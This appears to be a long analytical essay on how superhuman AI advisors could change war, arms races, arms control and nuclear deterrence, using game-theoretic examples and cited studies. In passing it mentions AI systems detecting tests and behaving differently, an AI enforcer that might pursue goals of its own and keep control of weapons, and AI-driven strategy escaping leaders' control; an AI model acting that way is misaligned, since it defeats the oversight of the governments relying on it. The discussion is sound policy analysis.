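Several reasons for doubting that states would fight a preventive war over superintelligence depend on ignorance, which superhuman advisors would reduce. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A leader who doesn't believe in a coming shift in power won't fight to prevent it. But if the shift were real, a leader with a good advisor would learn of it, and this reason for restraint would disappear.

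In a 2025 proposal, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, and think this threat could keep the peace. Mazarr replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would know when to attack, because intelligence about the other's progress would be unreliable and no obvious threshold separates safe AI from dangerous AI.

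Superhuman advisors would weaken some of these objections. They could estimate a rival's progress from its electricity use, purchases and hiring, and identify the few sites that mattered most. Leaders who now don't know when to attack might get a date and a list of targets. However, the rival's advisor could help spread out and hide those sites, and no advisor could make it safe to bomb a nuclear-armed country.

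Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. A discovery still has to be tested, and a new weapon still has to go into production. If he is right, better forecasts would reassure leaders on both sides that no single moment will decide the race. He says most reports already describe Chinese officials as seeing a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

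Even a very large lead might be less useful than leaders fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear forces, because the state could not reliably disarm the rival. If so, a trailing nuclear power is less like A in the steep case than it may believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. An advisor that corrected an exaggerated fear would therefore be valuable if leaders believed it.

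The best reason to expect restraint is probably the destructiveness of nuclear war. In Powell's long contest, a war that destroys half the prize isn't worth starting, however steeply a state expects to decline. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Control of Taiwan would affect future power in AI, so a concession over it could have the same effect as A giving up the island with the guns.

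Attacks could also be much smaller than a war. Mueller's list of possible methods includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, which a state may hope to use without being caught. Because such attacks seem to involve little effort or risk, even a modest expected decline could make them attractive, and they might then escalate. Advisors on both sides could help here, because if B's advisor could reliably trace an unexplained data center failure to A, A would have to expect retaliation.

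A state can also make falling behind less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. This would involve making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. In the strait example, if A's preparations kept its chance next year at 0.6 instead of 0.2, waiting would again be worth 1.5, and A would gain nothing by attacking. An advisor that predicted the decline early could help A prepare for it.

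### Promises by the state that is ahead

A state that is pulling ahead can promise not to abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers such a promise by the United States and describes two main difficulties in making it believable.

B has to keep its promise after power has shifted in its favor. A needs at least 1.5 over the two years, so even if B hands over the whole strait this year, it must give A 0.5 next year. By then A could be too weak to insist on more than 0.1. B would gain 0.4 by breaking the promise, so a public pledge is believable only if B would lose more than that in reputation or votes. According to the paper, American voters probably wouldn't punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country gained from it. A fine wouldn't solve the problem either, because an amount that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made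 far richer.

The intentions behind the promise may also change. B's next president may want to use an advantage that the current one would not, or the current one may have a change of mind once B is dominant. Even an advisor that read the current president's intentions perfectly would therefore tell A only part of what A needs to know.

One response is to send costly signals. Another is what the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the leading state to threaten another country's survival. The paper considers measures that wouldn't need major technical breakthroughs, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave. It also considers hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changes to the rules on who may use the systems and who may take the country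 to war.

Its more speculative ideas include escrow and automatic degradation. In the strait, escrow might mean that a neutral country holds parts that B's new missiles need to fly. Automatic degradation might mean that the missiles stop working unless both sides agree to renew them.

Such measures don't have to reassure a rival completely. According to the paper, a rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to crush other countries. Suppose A has similar doubts about B. It gives the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and each later claim a 50% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%. If that would be as bad for A as the steep fall, and any other outcome would be like the small fall, A doesn't attack, because 12.5% is below the 20% threshold.

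If A's advisor correctly raises the first two estimates to 90% each, the combined chance rises to about 40%, and A attacks unless B can bring the third estimate below 25%. A's uncertainty was previously enough to keep it from attacking, but better forecasting has made a promise of restraint from B necessary.

Some measures are easier to verify than others. A can read a published rule about war powers, but it can't easily tell whether the AI that B uses in secret follows the same principles as the one B has published. Measures that leave B vulnerable are more convincing, but B may not want them. Mueller observes that a state can't make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it exposed in order to reassure a rival. Speed is also a problem, because new laws and institutions may take years and a reputation for restraint takes longer.

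But the promise might need to last only a limited time. If A expects to catch up within five years, it needs protection only until then.

### Could AI enforce the promises?

People sign contracts with strangers because they expect the state to punish anyone who breaks them. Rival states have no comparable authority above them to enforce their agreements. Powerful AI might provide that enforcement. An AI system that controlled weapons could follow agreed rules for as long as the agreement lasted, even after the leaders who signed it had left office.

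Suppose A and B put B's new missiles under the control of an AI that both have inspected, with orders to block any attempt to push A's share below 0.8. B can then make the promise it couldn't make before. A gets 1.6, B gets 0.4, and neither has a reason to fight. If the arrangement worked, the two might hand over more weapons and spend the savings on other things. There are human precedents. The American states gave a new federal government military power over themselves, and members of the European Union have given up some of their sovereignty. But rival great powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to restrain them.

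Enforcing an agreement demands far more of an AI than giving advice, and an AI that forecasts wars better than any human could still be unfit to do it. A's advisor needs only A's trust, and A's president can ignore its advice when it seems wrong. An enforcer needs the trust of both sides and enough force to stop the stronger one. It must also keep to its rules for years, even if the state that built it tries to change them.

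The enforcer doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Under the deal above, A gets 1.6 if enforcement works, but only 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 if it fails next year. A prefers the deal to war if it is at least 86% confident in the enforcer. If B instead gives A the whole strait this year and 0.6 next year, 80% confidence is enough, because A receives more before enforcement could fail.

Even 80% could be hard to reach. A can inspect the billions of numbers that make up an AI model without learning how the model will behave. If the two states trained the enforcer together, one might secretly corrupt the training, and they would also have to check any tool for detecting this. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. The enforcer's most important test would come only when B was strong enough to gain by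 escaping its control.

A would also need to know that B was not hiding other missiles. This part of verification is closer to an advisor's work, and superhuman advisors on both sides could make it much easier.

Leaders might come to trust such systems gradually. They will depend on AI as armies and economies become more automated, and the systems they already trust could explain why a settlement is better than a war. But if an enforcer turned out to have goals of its own, the two governments might be unable to take back the weapons it controlled. Even a reliable enforcer might permanently enforce terms that favored whichever state was stronger when the deal was signed.

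Rendall and colleagues add that if AI helps states bind themselves, it could assist coercion as well as cooperation. In the original dispute, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides. A might irrevocably program its forces to fight unless it gets 0.69, hoping that B will give in. If B has just programmed its own forces to fight unless A accepts 0.51, they go to war even though both would have preferred any deal in that range.

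Speed may be the hardest problem. AI could shift the balance of power within months, while building an enforcer, checking it and learning to trust it might take years. B would have to promise to stop growing stronger in the meantime. A could rely on that promise more than on a promise of good behavior after B has become dominant, because A could still attack if B broke it. But A would have to verify that B was keeping the promise, which could mean inspecting B's most secret data centers.

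## The security dilemma and arms competition under mutual foresight

Most military rivalry happens without a war or even a crisis. Suppose A buys twenty patrol ships to protect its shipping in the strait. The same ships could blockade B's main port, so B buys missiles that can sink them. The missiles can also sink merchant ships, so A orders more patrol ships. Both states have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

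Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The dilemma can arise without any mistake, since ships that one state builds for its own safety really could blockade another's port. But poor analysis can make it worse. In 1903, a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favored building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An AI advisor would be unlikely to overlook that possibility.

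### Offense and defense

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take territory than to hold it. Suppose each side can cancel $100 of new enemy weapons by spending $50. If A spends $100 million, B responds with $50 million, A with $25 million, and the race dies out. If canceling $100 takes $150, spending per round rises from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million, and the race continues until one side runs out of money. An advantage for offense can also make it beneficial to strike first in a crisis.

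The other variable is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that buys only forts shows its neighbors that it isn't about to attack, and they get a warning if it starts buying something else. Many weapons are harder to classify. For example, Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses, even though they look harmless.

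| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Peaceful states have to arm like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **They look different** | Attacks may still pay, but aggressors give warning | Both sides can be safe without alarming each other |

A clearer view of the military situation can calm rivals or alarm them. Jervis thinks that if Europe's armies had known in 1914 how strong the defense was, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. But he also thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if American and Soviet leaders had understood their position. Both countries relied on bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could destroy, which gave each a reason to strike first.

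### Two payoff tables

Whether better knowledge of a rival's intentions slows an arms race depends on what each side wants. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **A arms** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. If p is the chance that B restrains itself, restraint gives A an average payoff of 4p, and arming gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better if p is above two-thirds. If A and B each put the other's chance of restraint at 60%, both arm, although both would prefer that neither did. Advisors that correctly raised both estimates to 90% would stop the race.

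Improving only one side's estimate might not be enough to keep both from arming. Suppose state A is 90% sure that state B wants mutual restraint, but B is only 60% sure that A does. B arms out of fear. A's advisor predicts this, so A arms too, despite having few doubts about B's aims. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, note that in this kind of game, strong enough distrust on either side makes both sides arm. This is a good reason to want excellent advisors in both states.

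Early warning would also help. If A's advisor spotted B's program in time for A to catch up, A would suffer less from holding back while B armed. Raising A's payoff in that case from 0 to 1 lowers the trust A needs from 67% to 50%, and raising it to 1.9 lowers the trust needed to about 9%.

Now suppose that arming against a restrained rival pays 5 instead of 3.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
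| **A restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **A arms** | 5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Arming now gives A 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p it gets from holding off, whatever p is. A arms even if it is certain that B won't, because it wants the advantage. B does the same, so both get 2 when they could have had 4, and perfect knowledge of each other's intentions wouldn't change this.

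A clear view of each other's actions can still help if the two states face the same choice every year. Suppose each state restrains itself until it sees the other arming, and then arms forever. A state that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 for one year, then 2 instead of 4 every year after that. It gains nothing by cheating if it values each year's payoff at least a third as much as the previous year's. If it can get 5 for two years before the other state notices, that threshold rises from a third to 58%. An advisor that quickly detected secret arming could therefore keep two greedy states from arming, which mutual understanding alone could not do.

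### Fear or ambition

Jervis developed two models of how such rivalries work, which Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler describe in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022). In the spiral model, both states want safety, and each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. In the deterrence model, one state is ambitious, and concessions only encourage it.

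Better perception has opposite effects in the two models. In a spiral, each side learns that the other is afraid, and the tension eases. When a peaceful state faces an ambitious rival, it learns that it has been too trusting and arms or fights sooner. Jervis thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when they had the military advantage. In the stag hunt, if a peaceful A discovers B's ambition, it arms and gets a payoff of 2 instead of 0, so A is right to spend more on its military.

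An advisor might help a government most by telling it whether its rival is aggressive or insecure. Leaders have made mistakes in both directions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and suggested that any country that objected had a guilty conscience. He did not allow for the possibility that an innocent country might object out of fear. Jervis argues that in the 1930s the British were so alert to the danger of a needless spiral of hostility that they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

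Some states fit neither model neatly. Booth and Wheeler discuss the possibility that each side believes it can be safe only if the other isn't. Such a state is afraid, but it behaves as if it were in the prisoner's dilemma. If an advisor correctly detected B's fear and recommended a concession, B might take the concession and keep arming.

Even two peaceful states with good information may end up in conflict. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model of a single encounter that spirals between peaceful states should account for few conflicts, especially as information improves. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where encounters repeat, such conflict can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misreading any one action shrinks toward zero.

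Misreading a rival is more dangerous when the rival doesn't know it has been misread. Suppose B mistakes one of A's rescue drills for a rehearsal of an invasion and moves troops to the coast. If A knows about the mistake, it can treat the troops as a frightened reaction, but otherwise they look like unprovoked aggression and A responds in kind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that cooperation can eventually return after misreadings known to both sides, but private ones can trap the two in permanent conflict. In a long rivalry, even a very rare misreading will probably happen eventually. A's advisor would therefore have to keep track of what B thinks it has seen, as well as what A has done.

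### Proving peaceful aims

A state can claim to be peaceful or tough whether or not it is, so the claim alone is weak evidence. But Kydd argued that a peaceful state can always signal its intentions through a gesture of restraint that an ambitious state wouldn't be willing to copy. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains his model and tests it on people.

Two states each choose twice between restraint and arming, first over something minor and then over the main issue. In Yoder and Haynes's version, a peaceful state gets 2 if both restrain themselves, 1 if it arms alone, 0 if both arm and −1 if only its rival arms. An ambitious state gets 1 if both restrain themselves and 2 if it arms alone, and its other payoffs are the same as a peaceful state's. The first choice has the same payoffs on a smaller scale.

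Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is peaceful. If they had a single choice to make, a peaceful state would arm, because it would risk restraint only if that chance were at least 50%. The table shows what changes if they first face a smaller choice, such as whether to put guns on a minor island. It gives each state's average total payoff, assuming the rival will take restraint over the island as proof of peaceful aims.

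| Stakes of the first choice, relative to the main issue | Peaceful state restrains itself | Peaceful state arms | Ambitious state restrains itself | Ambitious state arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| One-half | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

If the island is worth a tenth as much as the strait, an ambitious state will give it up to fool its rival, so restraint doesn't show that a state is peaceful. If the island is worth as much as the strait, even a peaceful state won't risk restraint. At half the strait's value, only peaceful states show restraint, so two of them can then safely cooperate over the strait. Some level of stakes separates peaceful states from ambitious ones however low the trust, but the stakes must be smaller when trust is lower.

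Superhuman advisors could help find that level. With 20% trust, the island has to be worth between about 0.4 and 0.67 of the strait. With 30% trust, it has to be worth at least 0.6, so a gesture worth half the strait would no longer be convincing. A government that misjudges how much trust there is can easily offer too little or too much, and human diplomats cannot measure trust precisely.

The laboratory results suggest that advisors could also help states interpret gestures. Yoder and Haynes found that medium stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted, but that people cooperated much less often than his model implies. Even after the most convincing gestures, many remained unsure of their partners, and low initial trust did lasting damage. Some of this probably came from faulty inference, which a better reasoner would avoid. But people may also have had good reason to be wary, since a real partner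 may not behave as a model predicts.

If B were ambitious, its advisor could look for gestures that only seem like sacrifices, such as scrapping ships that a secret new missile has made useless. A's advisor would have to work out what the ships were still worth to B.

Sometimes the best way to reassure a rival is to let it protect itself. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. Few generals would suggest helping an enemy this way, but an advisor with no attachment to a military service might.

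### When both sides improve equally

If two advisors improve at the same rate, one side may still gain an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, argue that equal growth in military capabilities often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is a land border. If both armies are tiny and then double, the attacker can send more soldiers through the many unguarded stretches. If both keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole border.

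They see the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose A's naval software has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. B can exploit only the flaws that it has found and A has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, B can exploit about 9. That number rises to about 25 at 50%, then falls to about 9 at 90% and zero at 100%.

Planning might work in a similar way. If the flaws were instead 100 possible surprise attacks on A, each of which A could block if its advisor thought of it first, moderately good advisors on both sides would make A less safe, and extremely good ones would make it safer. But B needs only one plan that A has missed. When both advisors find 99% of the plans, B still has a 63% chance of having one. At 99.9%, the chance is about 10%.

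Planning differs from software in ways that could help either side. Two advisors with similar training might think of the same plans, in which case A would block most of what B had found. But A can patch software in a day, while closing a gap in its coastal defenses may take years, and A may not have the money to close every gap it knows about. New weapons also keep making new plans possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe limit their argument to growth in existing capabilities and consider the effects of new kinds of weapons much harder to predict. So equal growth in planning ability could well make surprise attack easier for a while, but nobody can say for how long.

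Forecasting could also start arms races earlier. Robert Trager, another contributor to the H-Diplo/ISSF collection, observes that states now compete over technologies that don't exist yet. If A's advisor predicts that B will have a new type of drone in six years, A may start on a countermeasure today, and B's advisor may detect the work. But the advisors could also show both governments how the race would end, which would give them a reason to negotiate before spending money on it.

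### Inspecting without spying

Arms races are puzzling for the same reason as wars, because both sides could agree on the balance of power they would end up with and save the expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of its output. They reject the obvious explanation, that states fear secret cheating, because weapons, unlike resolve, are visible, and a state could prove that it was keeping a deal by letting inspectors in.

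They think the main obstacle is that inspectors would see more than the weapons they came to check. Suppose a limit on missiles would save B 10% of the strait's value. A will sign only if it would have at least a 70% chance of catching B cheating, which requires visits to B's coastal bases. But the visits would also show A where B's guns are, raising A's chance of winning a war by 15 percentage points. A could then demand about another 15% of the strait. B would lose more than it saved, so it refuses. Fewer visits would be safe for B but wouldn't satisfy A.

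Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weak, but Britain feared they would expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreements covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

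AI could ease the trade-off if it reported only what the deal required. In the strait, an automated inspector might examine B's bases and tell A only whether B has more than fifty missiles. If that reduced the gain in A's chance of winning from 0.15 to 0.05, B would be better off with the deal and could sign it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this property filterability. He wants inspected states to be able to check what an inspection system collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but he says nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

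AI could also make the trade-off harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technologies such as AI and small satellites improve espionage as well as monitoring, so they don't always make agreements easier. Daley gives the example of a deal to declare large AI training runs in advance. Records of when chips were busy or broken might reveal how reliable a country's computers are, or how quickly it could mobilize them in an emergency. A state would also have to worry about what a much better AI could learn from the same records ten years later. That worry could lead it to share less, which would leave its rival less certain and more demanding.

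Arms agreements are more promising where no inspectors are needed. Suppose A's advisor learns to count B's missiles from satellite pictures. It may also learn where B's guns are, but it will do so whether or not B signs an agreement. B therefore loses nothing extra by signing, and A has the assurance it needs. For ships, bases and missiles, superhuman analysis could make agreements easier even while it left both sides more exposed. Agreements to limit AI itself are less promising because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can.

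Uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*. If AI advisors removed that uncertainty by forecasting politics better, they might prevent some agreements by removing a reason to sign them.

Verification also can't determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists did not set either number. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. An advisor could have estimated how many secret tests would go undetected with three inspections a year, but the two governments would still have had to decide how many they could accept.

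### Competition over the advisors

An AI advisor is a military asset that is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. It has to reason like an attacker to find gaps in A's coastal defenses, and it can use the same skill to find gaps in B's. B therefore has good reason to be alarmed when A improves its advisor, even if A does so for defensive reasons.

As with advanced AI in general, each side would want a better advisor even if it had no enemies. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma in that improving the advisor is the best choice whatever the rival does. But the competition need not be as wasteful as a naval arms race, in which the two fleets cancel each other out, because excellent advisors could do a lot of good in both countries. The greater danger is that a government afraid of falling behind may start using a new advisor before testing it properly. Espionage might reduce the pressure,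 because governments have less reason to race for a lead that a rival can quickly steal.

Competition could also shift decisions from leaders to AI models. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines states whose policies come mostly from AI models playing against other models. Partly on the basis of small experiments with current systems, he expects them to make dozens of moves a day in a constant search for advantage. Leaders might be afraid to step in because any pause would help the other side, and they could lose control of the contest.

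At that speed, even rare misreadings would become frequent. If the two sides made fifty moves a day and misread one in a thousand, they would misread one about every three weeks. But Jervis argues that breaking a large transaction into small steps helps rivals cooperate, because each can see whether the other has kept its word before risking much more. Fast advisors could build trust this way in weeks rather than years, if their governments told them to seek agreement instead of advantage.

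Rivalry could make it hard to leave military decisions to people. Suppose each president takes a night to review every military move. If A's president lets the advisor act on its own, A can make several moves before B's president has finished reviewing one. B then has a strong reason to do the same, even if both presidents would rather have kept control. They could agree that a person must approve each move, but to check that B was complying, A would have to inspect B's command system, which B would be very reluctant to allow.

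## Uncertainty that keeps the peace, and the risk of removing it

In most of the examples so far, doubt about a rival made a settlement harder to reach. There were exceptions, such as the case in which A made a safe offer because it wasn't sure enough that B was weak. Such caution matters most between nuclear powers, because a wrong guess could destroy both. If superhuman advisors removed the doubt, they could also remove one reason these states avoid fighting each other.

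### Threats that leave something to chance

A state's threat to start a nuclear war over a strait is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin that state too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how such a threat can still work. The state can create a real danger that a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread move will lead to a war neither side wants, without threatening to start one deliberately. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance."

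In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the gun is out of the window. The hitchhiker knows that the driver doesn't want to crash, but at that speed they may crash anyway. Schelling adds that this wouldn't work in a car that was safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, because the driver would never go that fast and no lower speed would frighten the hitchhiker.

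A small war between nuclear powers is frightening for the same reason, because it may grow. Schelling thinks this may have protected Quemoy, an island that Taiwan holds just off the Chinese mainland. Even if China and the Soviet Union expected everyone to be careful, they may have felt that nobody fully understood how small wars turn into big ones.

Suppose B values seizing an outpost in the strait at 2 and a nuclear war at -100. B holds back if it thinks the seizure carries more than about a 2% risk of nuclear war. If its leaders roughly guess that the risk is 5%, but their advisor correctly estimates it at 0.5%, they go ahead. The advisors might also lower the true risk, for example by telling false alarms from real attacks, but that would make small attacks more tempting. Ten seizures at 0.5% each carry almost a 5% total risk of nuclear war.

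However, Schelling's threat depends on the danger of a crash rather than on ignorance of the odds. If an advisor told the hitchhiker that the chance of a crash was exactly 5%, he would still have a good reason to drop the gun. The threat would fail only if the advisor could predict the speed at which the car would skid. Few crises are likely to be that predictable, because a lot may depend on how one frightened officer reacts.

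States could also use AI to make such threats. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that giving AI systems authority to retaliate could make a threat more credible. But deterrence also requires assuring a rival that it will be safe if it complies. If A can't easily call off its own machines, B may expect punishment whatever it does and so have little reason to hold back.

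### Ambiguous red lines

A state can also leave its intentions unclear on purpose. For decades, the United States has avoided a firm commitment either to fight for Taiwan or to stay out. The usual argument for this policy is that China has to plan for possible American intervention, while Taiwan can't count on American help and so has a reason not to provoke China.

Suppose an attack on Taiwan would be worth 1 to China if the United States stayed out and −4 if the United States fought. China holds back as long as it puts the chance of American intervention above 20%. If it puts that chance at 30% and its advisor then finds out what the United States would do, there is a 70% chance the advisor learns that the United States would stay out, which makes an attack worthwhile. But if the American president hasn't decided, the advisor can only report the 30%, and China still holds back.

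Whether ambiguity keeps the peace depends partly on how destructive a war would be. Suppose A holds ten small rocks in the strait, each worth 1 to B. A will fight when B takes one too many, but B doesn't know which rock that is, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. If B would lose 10 in a war, taking even the first rock is a bad gamble, with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, so B takes none. If B's advisor discovered A's breaking point, B would take every rock short of it, 4.5 on average.

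If B would lose only 5 from a war, each of the first four rocks is worth the risk. B then stops, but by that point the chance that it has started a war is 40%. An advisor that revealed the breaking point would remove that risk, although A would still lose some rocks. So ambiguity protected A when war would have been ruinous for B, but it created a risk of war when B had less to lose.

### Hiding places and second strikes

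Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Many states protect this ability by hiding missiles on submarines or moving them around on trucks. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once.

Suppose that A would gain 1 from a successful disarming strike on B and lose 100 from a failed one, because B would retaliate. A strike is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 99%. A's experts think there is a 20% chance that A's sensors can find all of B's submarines. A strike would have a 99.9% chance of success if the sensors can find them all and a 50% chance if they can't. The overall chance of success is about 60%, so A has no reason to consider a strike.

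Now suppose that A's advisor settles whether the submarines can be found. There is an 80% chance that they can't, which would make A even more cautious than before. But there is a 20% chance that they can, in which case the advisor, without making any mistake, would have created a situation in which A gains by starting a nuclear war.

The advisor would have to be extraordinarily reliable, though. A strike is worthwhile for A only if A is more than 98% sure that the submarines can be found. If the advisor gives the right answer 99% of the time, a "yes" raises A's confidence from 20% to only about 96%, which isn't enough. The advisor would have to be wrong less than about once in 220 answers. A couldn't rehearse the attack, so it couldn't easily check whether the advisor was that accurate. Leaders might also refuse to kill millions of people even if they calculated that a strike was worthwhile.

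B's doubts about the same submarines have the opposite effect. If B fears that A can find them, it may want to fire before it loses them. Horowitz argues that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. He suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could reportedly pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the leadership didn't respond. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was fully operational.

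A reliable finding that B's submarines are safe would therefore help both sides, because A would have no hope of disarming B and B would have no reason to fire early. If they aren't safe, the danger depends on who learns this first and how quickly B can respond. With symmetric advisors, B might discover the weakness as soon as A did. B could move the submarines within days, but replacing noisy ones would take years.

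### How far tracking has come

Horowitz describes several ways AI could expose hidden weapons. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence. Sensors along submarine routes, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they passed. Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project, aimed to train AI to track them better than people do.

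He also gives reasons to doubt that this would make a disarming strike possible. The attacker would have to locate every launcher in a large country at the same time, pass the positions to its forces and hit the launchers before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate through water. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but watching even them would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries as well as better AI.

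The 2026 war with Iran suggests how difficult the task is on land. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces used AI to help select targets and struck more than 10,000 of them in four weeks. Iran still had hidden missiles and drones, which its forces tried to fire before American drones found them. An attacker that misses some launchers can still win a conventional war, but it could lose several cities if it misses a few nuclear ones.

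The advantage could shift if research speeds up. Pruet and colleagues report that scientists have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic traces of submarines and to combine signals from different sensors. AI is also helping in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive detectors practical at sea, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in early 2026. They imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, navies would then have a century's worth of new technology, while some submarines now being planned would not yet have gone on patrol. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. His doubts are therefore more reassuring about this decade than about the whole working life of a new submarine.

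B's advisor would also help B hide. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve military deception so much that it could act as a "fog of war machine" and preserve nuclear deterrence. B has the advantage here because it can deter A without fooling A's advisor most of the time. If B's decoys create even a 2% chance that one armed submarine escapes, A's strike is no longer worth the risk.

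### When good advice hurts the side that receives it

An advisor can also harm its own side because the rival expects it to give good advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two games between an attacker and a defender. The games are not specifically about states, but they are easy to adapt to a naval setting.

In the first, fog will cover either the north or the south channel tomorrow, with equal probability. The defender can send its ships through one of the channels or keep them in port. At the same time, the attacker chooses between a blockade and a small raid on the port. The table gives the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

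| | Attacker blockades | Attacker raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Ships take the clear channel** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Ships stay in port** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Ships take the foggy channel** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an advisor, the defender keeps its ships in port, because a wrong guess about the fog would be a disaster. The attacker expects this and raids, so the defender gets 3. Now suppose an advisor privately tells the defender where the fog will be. Whatever the attacker does, the defender gains 1 by sailing through the clear channel, so it sails. The attacker knows about the advisor and expects this, so it blockades, and the defender gets 2. The advice was correct and the defender was right to follow it, but the defender would have been better off without the advisor. If the attacker hadn't known about the advisor, it would have raided and the defender would have got 4.

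The second game is about disclosure. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which.

| | Defender is strong | Defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an advisor, the attacker gets an average of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking. So it chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether the defender is strong or weak.

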